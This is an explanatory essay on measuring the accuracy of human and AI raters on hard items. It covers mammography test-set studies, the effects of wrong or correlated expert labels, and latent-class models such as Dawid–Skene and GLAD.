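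AI raters can also be sensitive to expectations. Lijo had a language model check AI-drafted briefs against company filings, with the costs of checking and of missed errors stated in its instructions. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than it did when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used only one model, but it suggests that the wording of a test can affect an AI rater's score.

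An organisation can reduce these problems by keeping the natural share of positive cases among the hard items, if it can get enough items. Otherwise it should withhold feedback during the test, count misses and false alarms separately, and compare raters by sensitivity or the area under the curve, which depend less on the cut-off.

### Hiding items in ordinary work

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could check the quality of ordinary work by routinely hiding cases with known answers in it. Raters would then judge these cases as they would any others, whereas they may behave differently in a test. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) report in *The "laboratory" effect* that radiologists interpreted the same mammograms better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory.

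Hidden items produce results slowly, however. Each radiologist in the hospital study saw about eight of them in nine months. At that rate, collecting 72 verdicts on hard items from one person would take almost seven years, even if every hidden item were hard. The researchers also had to invent patient records and keep the cases out of official reports. Hiding items from an AI rater is much easier, because the organisation can submit them in the same format as the rater's other work.

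Adding hard items at a higher rate can change how raters behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes simulated screening in which researchers inserted fake targets to make cancers seem more common. Participants found more of the real targets, but in one experiment false alarms rose almost threefold, and participants became no better at telling targets from healthy tissue.

### Do scores on a hard test predict performance at work?

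In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 US radiologists' test scores with their clinical records. Each radiologist judged one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them judged a fifth set of 110 about two years later. Each set contained either 15 or 30 cancers. Experts considered a third of the cancers in the harder sets subtle, compared with 13% in the easier sets. The radiologists knew that the sets contained extra cancers, but not how many.

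Sensitivity is the share of positive cases a rater flags. The table shows how closely radiologists' sensitivity ranking on the test matched their ranking in the clinic. On the test, a case was positive if the experts would have called the woman back for further examination. In the clinic, it was positive if she was diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| Test sets | Test results | Correlation with clinical sensitivity | 95% interval |
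|---|---|---|---|
| Few cancers, harder (two sets) | 36 | 0.46 | 0.16 to 0.69 |
| Few cancers, easier | 16 | 0.07 | −0.44 to 0.54 |
| Many cancers, easier | 11 | −0.10 | −0.66 to 0.53 |
| Many cancers, harder | 15 | −0.51 | −0.81 to 0.00 |
| All sets | 78 | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |

Difficulty alone did not make a test predictive. The harder set with many cancers had the most negative correlation, although so few radiologists took it that this may be chance. Miglioretti and colleagues find it reasonable that obvious cancers don't help distinguish radiologists, but less clear why fewer cancers would improve prediction. The correlation of 0.46 was the highest of the many they calculated, so a repeat of the study would probably give a lower one. For specificity, the share of negative cases that a radiologist correctly clears, the correlation was 0.24 on the same two sets and 0.14 overall.

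A correlation of 0.46 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of radiologists, the one with the higher test score would also have the better clinical record about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure would be about 55% at the low end of the interval and 74% at the high end. A hard test with a realistic share of positive cases may help an organisation decide whom to examine more closely, but it is weak grounds for choosing between two similar candidates.

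Earlier studies disagree about which skills carry over from the test to the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of 27 radiologists in which specificity on the test correlated with specificity in the clinic (0.41), but sensitivity showed no relationship. Another study, of 20 radiologists, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 for some measures, but none for specificity on the test. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* looked at improvement instead. Among its 41 participants, those with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve their cancer detection rate at work more (correlation 0.69), but so did those with lower specificity. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater willingness to flag cases rather than better judgement.

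These correlations could be weak largely because the test and the clinical record included few cancers. Suppose that radiologists' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the test and the clinic measure exactly the same skill. With 15 cancers in the test and 26 in the clinical record (the averages for the first four sets), chance alone would reduce the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.45. Raising it to 0.8 would take about 117 cancers in the test and 71 in the clinical record. At the rate in this study, an average radiologist would need about eight years to see 71 cancers.

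## What if the experts disagree or are wrong on the hard items?

All the scores so far for Raters A and B depend on the reference labels being correct. Experts also make mistakes, probably most often on hard items, and these mistakes distort the scores of every rater measured against the experts' labels.

When there are two possible verdicts, a rater matches the reference label if both are right or both are wrong. If a is the rater's accuracy, r is the accuracy of the labels, and their mistakes are unrelated:

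expected agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Suppose that the experts' labels are right on only 80 of the 100 hard items. B will match about 60 of the correct labels and 5 of the wrong ones:

| | True accuracy on hard items | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 50% | 50% |
| Rater B | 75% | 65% |
| Rater as accurate as the labels | 80% | 68% |
| Perfect rater | 100% | 80% |

Wrong labels don't change a guessing rater's score but lower a perfect rater's by 20 points, so they make raters look more alike than they are. B's lead over A on the hard items shrinks from 25 points to 15. If the labels on the easy items are all correct, A's overall agreement stays at 94.1% and B's falls from 93.9% to 92.9%. A's overall lead grows from 0.2 points to 1.2 because the experts made mistakes that B did not.

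An organisation that knows r can reverse the calculation:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

For B this gives (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 75%. But dividing by 0.6 widens the margin of error, from about 9 points to 16 with 100 hard items. The result also depends heavily on r. An assumed label accuracy of 90% would put B at 69%, and one of 70% would put B at 88%.

### When the rater and the experts make the same mistakes

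The formula fails if the rater and the experts tend to be wrong on the same items. Let w be the share of items on which both are wrong. Then:

agreement = a + r − 1 + 2w

If B's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', both would be wrong on 5 of the 100 hard items. If B repeated 10 of the experts' 20 mistakes, agreement would be 75%, the same as B's true accuracy. If B repeated all 20, agreement would be 95%. Agreement overstates a rater's accuracy whenever the rater repeats more than half of the experts' mistakes.

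Sharing the experts' errors can reverse a ranking even on a sample made up entirely of hard items. Suppose A is misled by the same features as the experts, instead of guessing at random, and makes all 20 of their mistakes and gets 30 other items wrong. A is still right on half the hard items, but now agrees with the labels on 70% of them, compared with 65% for B. Applying the correction makes this worse by raising A's estimated accuracy to 83%.

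Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, expect raters' mistakes to overlap because clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients. An AI rater trained on experts' verdicts could easily learn their mistakes too.

### Three expert mammographers

Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing a Gold-standard for Test Sets*, measured how much experts agree before their verdicts become a reference standard. Three senior radiologists who teach and specialise in breast imaging independently reviewed 314 screening examinations and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They did not know the women's outcomes. Of the women, 143 were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and the other 171 stayed free of cancer for two years.

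| Experts who would recall the woman | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 75 | 11 |
| Two | 38 | 25 |
| One | 17 | 71 |
| None | 13 | 64 |

The three experts agreed on 62% of the women with cancer and 44% of those without. One recalled 34% of all the women, another 51% and the third 66%, so they differed greatly in how much suspicion they thought justified a recall.

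On average, two of these experts agreed on 68% of the examinations. If each expert is right with probability r and their mistakes are unrelated, two experts agree on r² + (1 − r)² of items. That equals 68% when r is 0.8, so each expert would be right about 80% of the time.

But the experts' verdicts were clearly related. On average, each expert failed to recall 26% of the cancers. At that rate, if their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed the same cancer at most two or three times, but they did so 13 times. Some of those cancers may not have been visible in the images, in which case not recalling the woman was reasonable.

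Onega and colleagues argue for this reason that cancer status alone is a poor reference for recall decisions. A radiologist shouldn't lose marks for missing a cancer that the image doesn't show, and some findings need further tests even though they turn out to be harmless. But a label based on the experts' majority can penalise radiologists who are right. The majority would not have recalled 30 of the women with cancer, so a radiologist who recognised all 30 cancers would be marked wrong on each one.

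The experts met to settle examinations on which they had no majority about whether to recall the woman, the location and type of the finding, or its difficulty. Where only two had agreed beforehand, the group kept that decision for 93% of the women with cancer but only 53% of those without. The researchers recommend having at least three experts judge independently and then meet to reach a consensus. They caution that the experts viewed digitised films on ordinary computers, which may have increased the disagreement.

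### Inferring the answers from the raters' agreement

Some statistical models treat the correct verdicts as unknown and estimate them together with the raters' accuracy. The simplest comes from anthropology, where researchers may not know the right answers to the questions they ask members of a culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) uses the even-guessing model behind the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and defines a person's *competence* as the probability that they know an answer. When each question has two possible answers, a researcher can then estimate the product of two people's competences by doubling the share of questions they answer the same way and subtracting one.

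Three people form three pairs, which give three such products, enough to work out each person's competence. In a test with 40 true-or-false questions, the first and second students matched on 27 answers, the first and third on 25, and the second and third on 34. The products are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, which imply competences of about 0.35, 0.99 and 0.71. The competences calculated from the answer key were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80, so the method identified the weak student but was imprecise about the other two.

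The method did better with all 41 students who took the test. Competence estimated from matches between students' answers had a correlation of 0.93 with competence estimated from the answer key. Romney and colleagues inferred the answers by giving more weight to the more competent students, and got 39 of the 40 right. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly believed.

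*Cultural consensus theory* assumes that all the questions are equally difficult, that people answer independently, and that one answer key applies to everyone. The last assumption suits questions about a culture, where the researcher may want to know the shared belief itself. It is riskier for a diagnosis, whose correctness doesn't depend on what most people believe.

### One round of the Dawid–Skene algorithm

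Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more flexible model for patient records. It gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for items in each true category. The model can therefore represent a rater who misses many positive cases but raises few false alarms. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true categories from the confusion matrices and the matrices from the estimated categories.

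Walter and Irwig give data that illustrate the calculation. Three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The calculation can start from the majority verdict, which is positive for 76 men (4.5%). Compared with the majority, Rater 1 missed 11 of the 76 (14.5%) and wrongly reported thickening in 23 of the other 1,616 (1.4%). The same counts for Raters 2 and 3 complete the first set of confusion matrices.

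The next step calculates the probability that each man has thickening. For a man whom only Rater 1 called positive, the algorithm compares two products:

thickening: 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.0015

no thickening: 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129

The first number in each line is the share of men in that category, and the others are the probabilities of the three verdicts. The probability of thickening is 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0129), or about 10%. The other combinations of verdicts work in the same way:

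| Raters who reported thickening | Men | Probability of thickening | Expected number with thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% | 34.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% | 18.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% | 9.9 |
| Only 1 | 23 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Only 3 | 21 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Only 2 | 59 | 2% | 1.3 |
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.4 |

The expected total is 79.7 men instead of 76. Rater 1 did not report thickening in 13.8 of them (the sum of the four rows without Rater 1), so Rater 1's estimated miss rate rises to 17.4%. That completes one round. Further rounds repeat both steps until the numbers settle:

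| Share of thickening missed | Majority verdict | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 14.5% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Rater 2 | 25.0% | 29.7% | 35.6% |
| Rater 3 | 15.8% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

All three raters look better when judged against the majority verdict than they do under the model, but the final estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points.

The model can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, the first of which applies to 20% of items. Two mediocre raters choose the first category and a better one chooses the second. The probability that the majority is right is 11%, partly because the better rater rarely misses an item in the first category.

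This model needs at least three raters when there is one population and no outside information. With three raters and two possible verdicts, there are seven unknowns (two error rates per rater and the share of positive items). The counts of each combination of verdicts provide exactly seven independent numbers, so none are left to test the model's assumptions. A fourth rater raises the unknowns to nine and the independent numbers to 15, which leaves six for testing.

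### Adding item difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model uses the same confusion matrix for an evaluator on easy and hard items. In the running example, it would give A's judgments slightly more weight than B's on the hard items because A has the better overall record, even though A is guessing on those items.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD:

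ln(P / (1 − P)) = α × β

Here P is the probability of a correct verdict, α is the rater's ability, and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an α of 3 is right 95% of the time when β is 1 and 57% when β is 0.1. As items become harder, accuracy approaches 50%.

The researchers simulated 50 raters judging 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Every rater was right on every easy image. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of all the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. Since the raters made mistakes only on hard images, the error rates there were presumably twice as high. The paper states that good raters outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then have made almost no mistakes. The reported results make sense only if bad raters outnumbered good ones by 25 to 1.

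GLAD also improved on majority vote when online workers judged whether 160 photographed smiles were genuine. Its labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 72%. Labeling every smile fake would have matched the experts on 64%.

Like the earlier models with one ability per rater, GLAD can't describe A and B. It also can't allow for an item that misleads competent raters, because a rater's chance of a correct verdict falls below one half only when α is negative, which means the rater tends to be wrong on every item.

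### Six models compared

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four language datasets for which they had reference labels. All the models did about equally well on the two smaller datasets, with accuracies of about 99% and 94%. The results differed more on 800 pairs of sentences, where raters judged whether one sentence implied the other, and on 5,892 phrases that players had classified in an online game:

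| Share of labels inferred correctly | Sentence pairs | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 90% | 88% |
| All raters equally accurate | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | not fitted |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Dawid–Skene with partial pooling | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 93% | not fitted |

MACE assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or ignores the item and answers from habit. The two models that include item difficulty needed more verdicts per phrase than the game had produced.

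Allowing raters to differ clearly helped. Modelling item difficulty alone did not help, and adding difficulty to a model of the raters made no visible difference on the sentence pairs. Partial pooling did poorly on the phrases, probably because the model assumed a single population of players, while the game had a few excellent players and many weak ones.

These are accuracies over all items, so they don't show which model does best on the hard ones. But when Paun and colleagues excluded the items a model was least confident about, accuracy on the rest rose for every model. Each model therefore erred more often on the items it was least confident about, many of which were probably hard.

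### Why the models are weakest on hard items

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls conditional independence the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. It means that among items with the same correct label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. GLAD and cultural consensus theory make similar assumptions. Conditional independence is doubtful on hard items. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which raters marking names tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify ones.

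Experts who share mistakes can seem more accurate than they are. In an invented example, five experts judge 100 hard items. On 90 of them, each expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The other 10 contain a misleading detail that leads all five to the wrong verdict. Each expert's true accuracy is 72%, but any two agree on about 71% of the items, which would imply an accuracy of 83% if their mistakes were unrelated. The experts are unanimous on about 40 items and wrong on 10 of those, but a model that assumes unrelated mistakes would give each unanimous verdict a probability of more than 99.9% of being correct.

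The verdicts alone would hardly reveal the problem:

| Split among the five experts | Expected with the misleading items | Predicted by a model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 40 | 38 |
| Four to one | 37 | 41 |
| Three to two | 23 | 21 |

With 100 items, chance easily produces differences of this size, so two quite different accounts of the experts' accuracy fit the data about equally well. Statisticians would call the experts' accuracy *unidentifiable* or weakly identified in this case. Adding more experts with the same blind spot would make the model's estimates look more certain without making them more accurate.

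Correlated mistakes also distort comparisons between raters. If two raters share mistakes and a third doesn't, the model may count the pair's errors as correct and give the third a lower skill estimate. Walter and Irwig note that their X-ray results, in which Rater 2 looks worst, would also arise if Raters 1 and 3 made the same mistakes.

A few known answers can help a great deal. With the misleading items above, checking 12 randomly chosen unanimous items against their correct answers would expose at least one wrong verdict about 97% of the time. Some of the known answers have to be for hard items. Paun and colleagues used about five known items per category to establish which category was which in the model, but so few would give little information about accuracy on hard items, especially if the known items were easy.

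### Better reference labels

Later outcomes, such as biopsy results, are often the best source of known answers because they don't depend on the experts' opinions. But they can take years, and they may answer a different question from the one the rater was asked. For example, a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, but the radiologist was asked whether to recall her for more tests. Outcomes can also be missing for the most important cases. If a hospital takes biopsies only from women whom its radiologists recall, it won't learn promptly about the cancers they all miss.

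Independent adjudication is quicker. Adjudicators commonly re-examine only the items on which a candidate disagrees with the label, but this inflates the candidate's score. When the labels are 80% accurate and mistakes are unrelated, B disagrees with 35 labels on the 100 hard items. A perfect adjudicator would correct the 15 labels that were wrong where B was right, but would miss the 5 items on which B and the experts made the same mistake. B would therefore score 80% instead of the true 75%, and A would score 60% instead of 50%. To avoid this, adjudicators should also check a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which verdict came from the candidate.

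Another option is to build items whose answers are certain. Whitehill and colleagues used 100 computer-generated creatures whose sex was visible from the direction of their horns. The pictures were so small that people had to inspect them carefully. An organisation could similarly insert a subtle error into correct code. However, inserted errors may differ from those that occur naturally, so skill at finding them may not carry over to ordinary work.

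If the organisation can't be certain which labels are right, it can keep a probability for each label, as Passonneau and Carpenter recommend. It can then use the average probability as r in the correction for wrong labels, or include B as another rater in the model. Both methods fail if B and the experts share mistakes. Giving partial credit is less accurate. If a rater earned 0.8 of a point for matching a label that is 80% likely to be right, and 0.2 for choosing the other verdict, B would average 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 59%, on hard items with such labels. That is further from the true 75% than B's raw agreement of 65%, because the scoring doesn't use B's own verdict as evidence about the correct answer.

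### When to leave an item out

None of these remedies can supply a correct answer to an ambiguous item, and disagreement among experts isn't enough to show that an item is ambiguous. If Onega and colleagues had kept only the examinations on which all three experts agreed about recall, they would have dropped 151 of the 314, probably including many of the hardest. They would also have kept the 13 cancers that none of the experts recalled.

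A better test of whether an item is hard or ambiguous is to ask the experts, after they have discussed it, what would settle their disagreement. If they name a fact, such as a biopsy result or the output of a program, the item is hard and should stay in the set, with its label marked as uncertain until that fact is known. If they agree on the facts but read the criteria differently, the item is ambiguous and should be left out.

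Whether a mammogram is hard or ambiguous can depend on the question experts are asked. Whether the woman has cancer has a correct answer, even if nobody can see it in the image. Whether to recall her also depends on how much suspicion justifies a recall. Unless the instructions set that threshold, two experts can estimate the same chance of cancer and still give different verdicts.

The experts should classify items as ambiguous before they see the candidates' verdicts, so that nobody can drop an item because a favoured candidate got it wrong. The organisation should report how many ambiguous items it left out and why. It can put them back in the test once it has written a rule for how to judge them.
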